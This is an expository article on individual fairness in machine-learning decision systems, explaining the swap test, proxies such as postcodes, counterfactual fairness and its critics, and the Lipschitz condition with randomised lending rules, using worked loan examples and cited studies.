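# Individual fairness in machine learning: treating similar people alike, and why trained models often fail to

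## What does individual fairness require of a model?

Individual fairness requires a model to give similar outcomes to people who are similar for the task at hand. It concerns models that help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or bail. Researchers use the name for two related requirements. Under the strict one, changing only a person's race or gender must not change the decision. Under the general one, two people's outcomes may differ only as much as the people do, by some agreed measure.

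### A lender and its model

A lender, for example, approves or refuses loan applications, each of which lists facts about the applicant, called features. *Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi, 2020), a survey of fairness definitions, gives the usual features as credit history, the purpose and size of the loan, employment, income, marital status, gender, age, address and housing. A classifier is a program that takes one applicant's features and returns one of a fixed set of answers, here "approve" or "refuse".

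Many classifiers first compute a score, such as the estimated chance that an applicant will repay a loan, and then compare it with a decision threshold. If the threshold is 0.70, an applicant with a score of 0.74 gets the loan and one with 0.68 does not. The lender can change the threshold without changing the rest of the model.

To produce the scoring rule, the lender gathers past cases whose outcomes it knows, called the training set, and a learning algorithm adjusts the model until its scores fit those outcomes well. One public example of such data is the German Credit dataset, which *Fairness Testing* (Galhotra, Brun and Meliou, 2017) used in its experiments. It covers 1,000 people, with 20 features for each and a label of "good" or "bad" credit.

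Sensitive attributes, also called protected attributes, are features such as race, gender or age that should not by themselves change the outcome. The mathematics does not determine which features are sensitive. Galhotra and colleagues point out that a program that sorts pictures of cats from pictures of dogs ought to discriminate between the two, so the people responsible for a system have to name the attributes that should make no difference. The data can also limit the choice. The German Credit dataset has no entry for race, and it combines gender and marital status in a single feature, so a test that varies this feature may change both at once.

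### The strict form

Write *x* for all of an applicant's non-sensitive features, *a* for the sensitive attribute, and *f*(*x*, *a*) for the decision. The strict form of individual fairness is then

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′) for every *x* and every pair of sensitive values *a*, *a*′.

The swap test checks individual fairness for one applicant by changing "female" to "male" on her application, leaving everything else alone, and running the classifier again. If the two decisions differ, the two applications form a discriminatory pair.

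*Correct-By-Construction* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) distinguishes fairness for a single input from fairness over the whole input domain. A model is fair for a single input if that applicant's decision stays the same when the protected attribute is swapped. Fairness over the whole domain requires this for every possible applicant, including combinations of features that no one has ever submitted, so a single discriminatory pair violates it. Because few models could meet that standard, a pass or fail result carries little information, and experimenters usually report a swap rate, which is the share of tested inputs whose decision changes.

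The equation compares decisions, and a sensitive attribute can change a score without changing the decision. Suppose changing "female" to "male" adds 0.03 to every score and the threshold for a loan is 0.70. A woman who scores 0.74 gets the loan either way, while a woman who scores 0.68 would get it only if she were recorded as male. Gender affects both scores equally, but only the second woman belongs to a discriminatory pair. A model can therefore use gender to score every applicant and still have a low swap rate, provided few applicants score close to the threshold.

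If a lender has several sensitive attributes to consider, checking them one at a time can miss a difference that appears only when they are combined. *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)* (Ceragioli and Primiero, 2025) gives an example with 680 past cases that are alike except for two sensitive attributes, here called gender and age group. Among young women and older men, 90% had the good outcome, compared with 75% among older women and young men. Because of the group sizes, the rate is 79% for women as a whole, men as a whole, the young and the old. A model trained on these cases returns 79% for every applicant if it receives only gender or only age. If it receives both, it returns 90% for some applicants and 75% for others.

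The problem in that example comes from leaving one attribute blank. If the classifier always receives the complete application, strict fairness for gender and strict fairness for age guarantee strict fairness for the two together, because the decision stays the same when the gender is changed and again when the age is changed. A model that already has some failures can have more when both attributes are tested together. Galhotra and colleagues proved that adding an attribute to the set under test never lowers the swap rate.

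A model can satisfy the strict form without being accurate, as a lender does by refusing everybody. Zhang and Sun use the same reasoning to prove that a neural network can be fair before training begins, because a network with all its weights at zero gives every applicant the same answer. Such a network can hardly learn, so they suggest starting from random weights close to zero and using a verification program to prove that the resulting network is fair.

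### The general form

The swap test compares an applicant only with an altered copy of herself. It doesn't cover two real applicants who are nearly alike, such as one who earns 40,000 a year and another who earns 40,200 but is otherwise the same. Most people would consider it unfair for a lender to approve one and refuse the other for no better reason, whatever their genders.

The general form covers such cases. It needs a similarity metric, a function *d*(*x*, *y*) that gives the distance between two people for the task at hand. Here *x* and *y* stand for two whole applicants. The requirement is

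distance between the outcomes of *x* and *y* ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*),

which mathematicians call a Lipschitz condition. Applicants at distance zero must get the same treatment, applicants close together must get nearly the same, and the rule barely constrains applicants who are far apart. A looser version appears in Benítez-Peña, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*: whenever two people lie within some small distance ε of each other, their predictions must lie within ε′.

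A lender that gives only yes-or-no decisions has difficulty treating similar applicants alike, because any threshold separates someone just above it from someone just below. The usual formulation therefore uses a randomised classifier, which gives each person a probability of approval that can change gradually from one applicant to another.

### From Aristotle to software testing

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* (2001) traces the maxim behind individual fairness, "treat like cases as like", to Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* and *Politics*. It notes that the maxim is empty until someone says in which respects two cases must be alike. Aristotle saw this problem, and held that disputes about justice are largely disputes about which cases count as equal. In machine learning, the same dispute arises over the similarity metric.

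According to Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, the first fairness definitions for learned models appeared in the mid-2000s, in a field then called discrimination-aware data mining, and they compared the proportion of each group that received each outcome. *Fairness Through Awareness*, by Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), shifted the focus to individuals. Kamishima (2023), in *Re-formalization of Individual Fairness*, credits it as the first formal version in machine learning of the maxim that similar people should be treated alike.

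Dwork and colleagues wrote "Fairness Through Awareness" with a particular case in mind. In 2010 the *Wall Street Journal* described an online tracking network that sorted website visitors into 66 groups by browsing history, location and shopping habits. Capital One, a credit card company, used the groups to choose which card to show each visitor. Dwork and colleagues worried about steering, the illegal practice of guiding members of minorities towards worse credit offers. They proposed fixing a similarity metric for the task and making it public, then letting the company pursue its own interests as long as it treats similar people similarly. The "awareness" in the title is knowledge of who is similar to whom.

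The metric also makes the proposal hard to apply, because someone has to supply it before anyone can check a model. In 2017, Galhotra and colleagues avoided this problem by returning to the strict form, the narrowest case. They called a program causally fair with respect to an attribute if changing that attribute never changes the output, and they built a tool named Themis to measure departures from this standard. Themis generates random inputs that fit a description of valid applications, changes the sensitive attribute in each, runs the program on both versions and counts the inputs where the output differs. The resulting "causal discrimination score" is the swap rate. The method requires no metric or list of correct decisions because it only checks whether two outputs match, so a software engineer could use it to test a finished program for the strict form without looking inside it.

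### Equal rates for groups

Both forms differ in kind from group fairness, which is any requirement that some statistic be equal across groups. The statistic may be an error rate, such as the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses. The simplest requirement is statistical parity, under which each group must receive each outcome, such as approval, at the same rate. A lender that approves 30% of applicants under 40 and 40% of those over 40 misses parity by ten percentage points.

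*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (2026) compares individual fairness with parity between groups using six loan applicants, A to F. D, E and F have a protected attribute that is irrelevant to the loan. B, C, E and F have the one attribute that is relevant. A lender that approves B, C, E and F satisfies both requirements, because it approves two of the three applicants in each group and treats everyone with the relevant attribute the same. If the lender instead approves D in place of F, it still approves two of three in each group, so parity holds, but F is denied a loan despite being as eligible as B, C and E.

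Galhotra and colleagues give a starker example. They imagine a lender whose applicants belong to two races, green and purple. It approves a random 30% of purple applicants and the 30% of green applicants with the most savings. The approval rates are equal, so the lender does not discriminate by race under any measure of statistical parity. But it applies a different rule to each race. A green applicant with large savings is certain to get a loan, while the same person would have a 30% chance if they were purple.

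If savings follow the same distribution in both groups, we can calculate the hidden difference. Three applicants in ten are among the top savers, and the two rules disagree about each of them with probability 0.7. The rules disagree about each of the other seven with probability 0.3. The overall probability of disagreement is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. So a lender with no gap in approval rates would, on average, give 42% of its applicants a different answer if their race were different.

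Parity also leaves room for deliberate abuse. Dwork and colleagues describe a firm that meets its quota by deliberately choosing unqualified members of a minority, then later cites their poor results to justify discriminating. They also mention a milder version in hiring, where firms under audit interview enough minority candidates but take less care to invite the strongest.

A model can have equal error rates across groups, as well as equal hiring rates, and still treat similar people differently. Makhlouf and colleagues give an example of five women and five men applying for a job, where both sexes have the same hiring rate and error rates. One woman, with an education level of 12 and 8 years' experience, is qualified but rejected. A man with an education level of 11 and the same experience is hired. The two are similar on any sensible metric for hiring, so the different decisions violate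 the general form of individual fairness. A swap test on the woman's application would detect a problem only if the model would have hired her as a man.

A model can also satisfy the strict form of individual fairness while approving different groups at different rates. Suppose that older applicants have higher incomes and larger savings on average, and that the lender looks only at income and savings. Changing only an applicant's age cannot change the decision, so the strict form holds, yet the lender approves a larger fraction of older applicants than younger ones. Galhotra and colleagues raise this example out of a practical concern. Amazon's software for choosing where to offer free same-day delivery did not explicitly consider race, but its decisions correlated with race, and the company would have wanted to know.

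### One name, two meanings

Current papers use "individual fairness" in both senses. Zhang and Sun use it for the strict form, as do Ceragioli and Primiero, who note that the literature contains several non-equivalent definitions. Makhlouf and colleagues note that other authors reserve the term for the metric-based requirement of Dwork and colleagues.

Benítez-Peña and colleagues treat the strict form as a special case of the general one. This is right if the metric ignores the sensitive attribute, because two applicants who differ only in gender are then at distance zero and the Lipschitz condition forces their outcomes to be equal. But a metric can also take the attribute into account. Dwork and colleagues cite admissions offices that add points to the test scores of students from disadvantaged groups. Under a metric built this way, two students with the same raw score and different backgrounds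 can be a nonzero distance apart, so a model could treat them differently and still satisfy the general form.

The strict form does not guarantee the general one either. A lender that approved only people born on an even day of the month would pass every swap test for race and gender, but it would give opposite answers to applicants who were alike in everything relevant to a loan. A result about one form can therefore be false of the other, so the later sections state which form they mean.

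## Does deleting the sensitive attribute make a model individually fair?

A lender can pass the swap test for gender by taking the gender field off its application form. The classifier then works from the other features alone, so its decision is some function *g*(*x*), and

*f*(*x*, *a*) = *g*(*x*) = *f*(*x*, *a*′)

for everyone who could ever apply. Nobody has to run a test to confirm this. The one condition is that the classifier be deterministic, which means that the same input always produces the same answer. A program with a random element might approve an applicant on one run and refuse her on the next, and a tester could mistake the change for an effect of gender.

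Researchers call deleting the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness". *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) defines it as not explicitly using any protected attribute in the decision. This policy satisfies the strict form of individual fairness. But the proof holds for any function *g*, including one that infers an applicant's gender from the rest of the form and uses it to penalise women.

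### How a postcode can stand in for a group

Suppose a lender's score deducts 10 points from anyone who lives in postcode P, where 90% of group A and 10% of group B live. The form has no field for group, so changing an applicant's group never changes the decision, and the swap rate is zero. Yet members of A lose 0.9 × 10 = 9 points on average, while members of B lose 0.1 × 10 = 1 point. A lender that openly deducted 8 points from every member of A would produce the same average gap, but it would fail the swap test for applicants near the threshold.

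The postcode is a proxy, a feature that carries information about a sensitive attribute. If the two groups are the same size, someone who guesses "A" for every resident of P and "B" for everyone else will be right nine times out of ten. A single feature may reveal an attribute, as a first name on a CV often reveals gender. A combination of features that each reveal little may also reveal it. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives a person's browsing history as an example of such a combination.

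Dwork and colleagues call this redundant encoding, and they describe it as a successful attack on "fairness through blindness", their name for ignoring the attribute. In their Facebook example, deleting the fields for a user's sex and whether they are interested in men or women almost surely does not hide homosexuality, because years of online activity contain the same information. The encoding can affect decisions even if the company does not know it exists. They list redlining, in which lenders avoid whole neighbourhoods, as a well-known case.

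An obvious next step is to delete the proxies too. This works in the postcode example, because neither group loses anything without the deduction. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* notes that proxy removal is popular and that policymakers may come to expect it. Deleting proxies becomes difficult when the information is spread over hundreds of features, or when a feature is both a proxy and a good reason for the decision. Another approach is to use a similarity metric.

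Deleting the sensitive attribute can also make a fair model unfair. Kusner and colleagues imagine a car insurer that cannot observe how aggressively people drive. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race also prefer red cars, for reasons unrelated to their driving, and have no more accidents than anyone else. Let *u* be a driver's aggressiveness, *r* be race (1 for members of that race, 0 otherwise) and *c* be the preference for red, and suppose for simplicity that *c* = *r* + *u*. If the insurer deletes race and prices by *c*, it charges members of that race one unit more than equally aggressive drivers of other races. If it keeps race, it can compute *c* − *r* = *u* and charge for aggressiveness alone. Kusner and colleagues show that ordinary linear regression on race and car preference does this.

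The swap test gives the wrong result for both insurers. Changing race but not the car leaves the first insurer's price unchanged, so that price passes even though it overcharges one race. The same change moves the second insurer's price by one unit, so that price fails even though it tracks aggressiveness.

### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed a different test to deal with such cases. A decision is counterfactually fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group, together with everything that group membership causes. The test needs a causal model, which is a set of equations stating how each feature arises from other features and from unobserved background factors *U*. Write *Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) for the decision that someone with background factors *U* would get if their sensitive attribute were *a*. The requirement is

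P(*Ŷ*(*a*, *U*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a*′, *U*) = *y* | *x*, *a*)

for every decision *y* and every alternative value *a*′. Both sides condition on the person's actual features *x* and actual attribute *a*, because these are the evidence about the background factors. Probabilities appear because the evidence rarely fixes those factors exactly.

Take a member of group A who lives in P and scores 45 against a threshold of 50. She would score 55 outside P, so the deduction costs her the loan. Assume that group membership affects where people live, for instance through a history of segregated housing, and affects nothing else on the form. To complete the model, give each person a hidden number *u*, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and suppose that members of A live in P when *u* is below 0.9 and members of B when it is below 0.1. This reproduces the 90% and 10%. The calculation has three steps:

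1. Infer her background factors, a step called abduction. Apart from the postcode, her application is worth 55 points. Since she belongs to A and lives in P, her *u* lies somewhere between 0 and 0.9.
2. Change her group from A to B and leave her background factors as they are (action).
3. Recompute what group membership causes, and then the decision (prediction). As a member of B she would live in P only if her *u* were below 0.1, which has a probability of 1/9. With probability 8/9 she would live elsewhere, score 55 and get the loan.

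Her actual chance of approval is zero and her counterfactual chance is 8/9, so the lender's score is not counterfactually fair, although it passes the swap test for every applicant. Some researchers, including Benítez-Peña and colleagues, also use "counterfactual" for the plain swap, which would leave her in P with 45 points. *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2025) argues for the fuller change on the grounds that most protected attributes are social constructs. If race has shaped where someone lives or what they earn, changing only the race field leaves out much of what belonging to that race involves.

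Kusner and colleagues prove that a decision is counterfactually fair if it depends only on things that the sensitive attribute does not cause. Our lender could meet this condition by ignoring the postcode, and the applicant would get her loan. In many problems, though, the attribute influences all or nearly all of the features, so the modeller has to estimate hidden factors instead.

"Counterfactual Fairness" tested its approach on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, predicting first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades and entrance-exam scores. The paper assumed that race and sex had biased all the scores, so no observed feature was safe to use directly. One of its fair predictors used an estimate of a hidden quantity called "knowledge". The other used the part of each student's scores that race and sex did not predict. The typical error (root-mean-square) was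 0.873 for a model with every feature, 0.894 for one without race and sex, 0.929 for the knowledge predictor and 0.918 for the other fair predictor. Some of the fair predictors' extra error may be desirable, because error was measured against first-year grades, which the paper also assumed were biased.

They then changed students' race within the causal model and recomputed the predictions. The predictions of the model without race and sex still shifted, but less than the full model's. Changing sex made little difference to either model's predictions, because sex had only a weak effect on the scores in the fitted equations. So deleting race and sex helped, at least if the "knowledge" model is correct, as the test assumed.

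### Disputes over the causal model

That assumption is the weak point of the approach. The 8/9 chance that our applicant would have lived elsewhere as a member of B came from a rule that put members of B in P when *u* was below 0.1. Suppose the rule instead puts them in P when *u* is above 0.9. The postcode still holds 10% of group B, so the data look identical, but now our applicant would certainly have lived elsewhere. If the hidden number that places people in A is unrelated to the one that places people in B, the chance is 9/10. Even if an experiment could assign people to groups at random, it would find the same 90% and 10% under all three rules, so it could not show which one is right.

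Kusner and colleagues concede that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, and they advise treating a causal model as a provisional conjecture, to be revised when new data contradict it. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) goes further and argues that models with independent background factors, like the one above, often cannot capture the correct counterfactuals. Independence may fail, for example, if members of one group apply for loans only when their finances are unusually strong. Group and background factors are then related among the people in the lender's records, even if they are unrelated in the population.

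The score in the postcode example is unfair under all three rules, but other disagreements reverse the verdict. *When Worlds Collide* (Russell, Kusner and colleagues, 2017) describes a university that predicts which students will graduate on time. A strict meritocrat might insist that study hours are the student's own doing and should stay fixed when the model changes the student's race. Someone could say the same of our applicant's choice of postcode. She would then stay in P in the third step and score 45 either way, and the lender would pass the test. More data would not settle this, because the dispute is partly about which influences of group membership are unfair.

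Requiring a classifier to be fair under every possible causal model does not help. Russell and colleagues point out that each additional model adds constraints, until only classifiers that give everybody the same answer remain. They instead take a few rival models and require approximate fairness in all of them. This means that, with high probability, changing the attribute may move the prediction by at most a small amount ε. Training penalizes larger changes. On data about reoffending, with two causal models, the classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant answer even under strict settings, and they came close to the accuracy of unconstrained classifiers as ε grew. A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the work, objected that the method still needs a finite list of candidate models and asked where that list would come from. The method protects against choosing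 the wrong model only if the right one is on the list.

### Can race or sex be changed on its own?

Some critics reject the question behind counterfactual fairness. An older form of the objection is that only things people can manipulate are causes, and nobody can manipulate a person's race. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) traces this to the statistician Paul Holland's maxim "no causation without manipulation". The usual reply is that nobody can move the moon either, yet its gravity causes the tides.

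Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a legal scholar, thinks that exchange misses the real difficulty. *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* argues that the problem is the theory of race behind the counterfactual, rather than the practical limits on manipulating race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, illustrate the problem with Catholicism. Mass is part of what Catholicism is, so a causal diagram with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" mistakes part of Catholicism for an effect of it. If all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, the word "Catholic" would no longer mean what it does now, so nobody can measure the effect of being Catholic with the Mass removed.

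Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex works the same way. In the 1970s, Berkeley's graduate school admitted 44% of its male applicants and 35% of its female ones. The gap arose because women applied more often to competitive departments, and it vanished within departments. Causal analysts treat choice of department as an effect of sex. In Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex, so an analyst cannot change one and assume that the other stays the same.

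Kusner and colleagues anticipated some of this. They treat "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes that may each be possible alone but are impossible together, and they think denying that race can be a cause is counterproductive. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, answer that this only justifies a convenient assumption. They think counterfactual fairness probably commits its users to seeing race as a biological trait, a theory they reject as scientifically outdated. They also describe the method as holding everything else about a person the same, which fits the swap test better than it fits Kusner and colleagues' definition. They later ask how anyone knows which features do not depend on race, and that question does apply to the definition.

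Several philosophers have tried to defend causal tests while accepting that race is socially constructed. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, proposes that such tests change a signal of race, as an experimenter does by changing the name on a job application. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, compare race to a colour. A bird trained to peck at anything red pecks at a crimson object because the object is red, even though nobody can make the object stop being red without also changing its crimson shade. Similarly, race can be a cause even though changing it means changing the features that make it up. The modeller must specify these features, and Mossé and colleagues accept that different choices lead to different conclusions about whether discrimination occurred.

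Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, disputes a premise he finds on both sides, that an effect of race must hold everything else equal. A researcher can compare a prosecutor's file on a Black suspect with a file on a white suspect arrested in the same poor neighbourhood, or in a neighbourhood where white suspects are more typically arrested. Both comparisons define a causal effect, and the researcher has to choose between them on substantive grounds. The choice can change the result. When Leavitt reanalysed a campaign experiment, Hispanic voters showed no detectable preference for a Hispanic candidate when all else was equal, but a clear preference when the candidates' other traits varied with ethnicity.

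Leavitt's argument is a good answer to the claim that causal tests of discrimination make no sense, but it gives less support to counterfactual fairness. He compares one decision-maker's responses to two different people, so he never has to say what either of them would have been like in another group. Counterfactual fairness requires saying this about each applicant. The swap test also avoids the problem, because a program's input is easy to edit, but the critics would still ask what an edited race field represents.

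### An audit that resets the proxies

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, August 2026) describes an audit that tries to work without a causal model. The audit divides a candidate's features into merit features and "protected proxies", sets the proxies to the values of a privileged group, leaves the merit features unchanged and scores the candidate again. If the decision changes, it flags the case for a human reviewer. In the worked example, a rejected candidate's score rises from 28.1 to 66.3, enough to advance.

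The candidate is a record in Adult, a public dataset of American census data, and "advance" stands for an income above $50,000. Barach trained the scoring model himself, a logistic regression that received sex, race and whether the person was over forty. The audit resets these same three fields as proxies and keeps education, working hours and type of employer fixed, so it is close to a swap test on three attributes at once. In an itemised explanation, sex accounts for 9.83 points of the candidate's loss, age for 7.16 and race for 4.52. The total is about 21.5 points, well short of the 38-point change, because the explanation uses a linear approximation to the scores.

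The method assumes that someone can sort the features correctly and that the baseline is the favourable one. The second assumption looks doubtful here. Resetting the fields changed 8.0% of all decisions, with 0.90% going from rejection to advance and 7.1% from advance to rejection. In a logistic regression, an advance can become a rejection only if the baseline value of at least one of the three attributes lowers the score.

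Barach reports that correcting every flagged decision raised the ratio of women's advancement rate to men's from 0.078 to 0.449, still below the 0.80 threshold under which American regulators see a warning sign. He attributes the remaining gap to merit features such as education and hours, which are correlated with sex.

If the employer deleted the three fields, the audit would find no change for anybody, but those correlations would remain. The score of the applicant from postcode P would rise from 45 to 55, and the audit would flag her refusal, only if the auditor had listed her postcode as a proxy. If the auditor had classed it as merit, her score would stay at 45.

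## How does the Lipschitz condition define similar treatment?

In the postcode example, the Lipschitz condition rules out the unfairness that the swap test did not detect, provided the similarity metric does not depend on postcode. The refused applicant from P and an otherwise identical applicant from elsewhere are then at distance zero, so they must get the same treatment. Dwork and colleagues state the condition for randomised classifiers.

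### The definition

Write *M*(*x*) for the probabilities that a classifier *M* gives person *x*, such as 0.6 for "approve" and 0.4 for "refuse". To decide about *x*, the lender draws one outcome with these probabilities. Let *D* be a measure of how far apart two such sets of probabilities are, and let *d* be the similarity metric. The classifier satisfies the Lipschitz condition if

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every two people *x* and *y*.

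The metric must never be negative, must be the same in both directions and must put each person at distance zero from herself. For now, this section assumes that someone has supplied a metric. The Lipschitz condition sets only an upper limit on how much two people's probabilities can differ, so a classifier that gives everybody the same probabilities always satisfies it.

Dwork and colleagues consider two choices of *D*. The first is the total variation distance,

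*D*(*P*, *Q*) = ½ × the sum over all outcomes *o* of |*P*(*o*) − *Q*(*o*)|.

Suppose a card company shows each customer one of three credit cards, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for one customer and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for another. The total variation distance between these distributions is half of 0.1 + 0 + 0.1, which is 0.1. For a yes-or-no decision, this distance is the gap between the two approval chances, |*p*(*x*) − *p*(*y*)|. The Lipschitz condition therefore allows two applicants at distance 0.1 to have approval chances of 60% and 50%, but not 60% and 45%.

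The second choice is a relative distance, based on ratios:

*D*(*P*, *Q*) = the largest value of |ln(*P*(*o*)/*Q*(*o*))| over all outcomes *o*.

The two measures differ most when an outcome is rare. Approval chances of 1% and 3% are 0.02 apart in total variation, as are chances of 50% and 52%. In relative distance, the first pair are about 1.10 apart and the second about 0.04, because one applicant in the first pair is three times as likely to be approved as the other. Relative distance therefore suits decisions where a small absolute gap matters a lot, such as admission to a programme that takes one applicant in fifty.

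The choice of distance also affects how the metric must be scaled. Total variation never exceeds 1, so the metric has to put very different people close to 1 apart. Relative distance has no upper limit, so the metric can put them 5 or 50 apart, which is why Dwork and colleagues think relative distance may be the better choice. It is also stricter, since a classifier that satisfies the condition in relative distance also satisfies it in total variation under the same metric. Under relative distance, if one person has no chance of some outcome, nobody at a finite distance from her may have any chance of it either.

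The strict form of individual fairness is the case *d* = 0. Under total variation, it is the only requirement if *d* = 0 for any two applications that differ only in the sensitive attribute and *d* = 1, which imposes no limit, for all other pairs. A randomised classifier must then give both versions of an application the same chance of each outcome, though the outcomes drawn can still differ.

### The lender's best fair rule

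Many classifiers satisfy the condition for a given metric, and the lender may pick the one that suits it best. Let *L*(*x*, *o*) be the lender's loss if person *x* gets outcome *o*. Dwork and colleagues minimise the average expected loss subject to the Lipschitz condition for every pair of people. The expected loss and the constraints are linear in the unknown outcome probabilities, so this is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The program can still be large, since 10,000 applicants form about 50 million pairs. Its solution also covers only those applicants, so the lender needs another method to extend the rule to new ones.

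The lender's own interests determine the loss function. One lender might want customers with good credit and another might want customers with poor credit, and both can optimise their own loss functions under the same public metric.

Take three applicants, A, B and C, with *d*(A, B) = 0.1, *d*(B, C) = 0.5 and *d*(A, C) = 0.6. The lender expects to lose 1.5 if it refuses A, who would be a profitable customer, and to lose 1 each if it approves B or C. Its expected total loss is

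1.5 × (1 − *p*(A)) + *p*(B) + *p*(C),

where *p* is each person's chance of approval. Without any fairness condition it would approve A, refuse the others and lose nothing.

Under total variation, the lender does best for any given *p*(A) by giving B and C the lowest chances the condition allows. These are *p*(A) − 0.1 for B and *p*(A) − 0.6 for C, or zero where these are negative. Each increase of 0.01 in *p*(A) reduces the lender's loss by 0.015, and up to 0.1 nothing offsets this reduction. Between 0.1 and 0.6, B's chance has to rise by the same amount, which adds 0.01 to the loss, so the lender still gains. Beyond 0.6, C's chance has to rise as well, and the lender's overall loss starts to increase.

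| *p*(A) | *p*(B) | *p*(C) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.10 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.30 |

The optimum is *p*(A) = 0.6, *p*(B) = 0.5 and *p*(C) = 0, with a loss of 1.1. A is worse off than under the unconstrained rule, which would have guaranteed her a loan, while B benefits from resembling her. The relative distance would rule this solution out, because C has no chance of a loan and the others have some.

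If the lender can't randomise, it has to treat all three people alike, as the next few paragraphs prove. Approving everyone gives a loss of 2 and refusing everyone gives a loss of 1.5, so it refuses everyone. Randomising lowers the loss by 0.4 and gives two people a chance of approval they would not otherwise have.

### Why a hard threshold fails

A deterministic classifier gives one outcome probability 1 and the rest probability 0. If it approves *x* and refuses *y*, the total variation distance between their outcome distributions is |1 − 0| = 1. The Lipschitz condition then requires *d*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 1, so the classifier breaks the condition whenever it gives different decisions to two people less than 1 apart. Under relative distance, the two distributions are infinitely far apart, so no finite *d*(*x*, *y*) satisfies the condition.

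Suppose that A is less than 1 away from B, B is less than 1 away from C, and so on to Z. A deterministic rule that satisfies the condition must give each person the same answer as the next, so it must give A and Z the same answer, however far apart they are. If chains like this connect everyone in a population, the rule must give everybody the same answer.

A hard threshold on a continuous score is the most common rule of this kind. If the threshold is 0.70, two applicants could score 0.7001 and 0.6999 and get different outcomes. The distance between two such applicants can be arbitrarily close to zero, but the difference between their outcomes is always 1, so the threshold violates the condition. Multiplying the metric by a constant doesn't help, because some possible pair will be close enough to violate the new limit too.

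Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, study applicants who can raise their scores through effort and do so when approval is worth it. Suppose the threshold is 50 and approval is worth the effort of gaining five points. An applicant at 45.1 raises her score to 50 and gets the loan, while one at 44.9 doesn't try. The jump in decisions has moved from 50 to 45, and there is now also a jump in effort, because the first applicant spends nearly five points' worth and the second spends none. For scores that always change when the features do, Zuo and Khalili prove that a fixed threshold breaks the Lipschitz condition for both decisions and effort, whatever the constant.

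Their remedy is to draw the threshold at random from a probability density that never exceeds a cap *L*. If two applicants' scores differ by δ, their chances of approval then differ by at most *L*δ. Since the total probability is 1, a cap of 0.1 spreads the threshold over at least ten points. A linear program finds the density with the lowest error rate under the cap.

They tested this on 5,000 simulated applicants drawn from published American credit-score distributions. They measured accuracy by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, and unfairness by the largest ratio of the difference in two people's outcomes to the distance between them. The best fixed threshold had an F1 score of 0.986 and a ratio of 4.42, though that ratio would grow without limit as the sample grew. A random threshold with a cap of 0.1 lowered the ratio to 0.10 and the F1 score only to 0.975.

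On records of 18,692 law students, with passing the bar exam as the outcome, predictive performance dropped more. A cap of 1 reduced the ratio from 3.16 to 0.56, but the F1 score fell from 0.680 to 0.587. The method used law-school grades as the score, probably on a much narrower scale than the credit scores, so even a loose cap blurs the threshold considerably. The method also works only where a single score can rank the applicants.

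### Is a lottery an acceptable price?

The Lipschitz condition limits how much the chances of approval can differ between similar people, but they can still get different decisions. In the three-applicant example, the lender rejects A 40% of the time although it expects her to be profitable. If it makes a separate random draw for each applicant, A and B get different decisions with probability 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, even though they are only 0.1 apart. Two identical applicants, each with a 50% chance of approval, would also get different decisions half the time.

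Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) point out in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization* that one person can also get different answers on different tries, which violates an ordinary sense of fairness and can be exploited. An applicant with a 1% chance of approval on each try has a 95% chance of being approved at least once in 300 tries.

The lender can partly fix both problems by drawing one random number *r* between 0 and 1, using it for every application, and approving everyone whose approval chance is at least *r*. Reapplying then no longer helps. A and B get different decisions only if *r* falls between 0.5 and 0.6, which has probability 0.1, the same as the distance between them. Wu and colleagues prove that this shared threshold preserves the Lipschitz condition on average over the draw, and that no other method of turning a randomised classifier into a deterministic one does better.

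But once the lender has drawn *r*, it again has a hard threshold that separates some close pairs. Wu and colleagues show that if a lender chooses at random among *N* deterministic rules, at least one of which distinguishes between applicants, some pairs must violate the condition by at least 1/*N*, even on average over the choice. The same draw also decides every application, so with probability 0.4, *r* exceeds 0.6 and the lender approves none of the three.

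They propose a compromise for metrics that allow locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts people into buckets at random so that two people land in different buckets with probability equal to their distance. Each bucket gets its own randomly drawn threshold. Close pairs usually share a threshold, and the many separate draws keep the overall number of approvals steadier. In one of their examples, there is at least a three in four chance that at least 76% of the pairs within a distance of 0.05 get the same decision.

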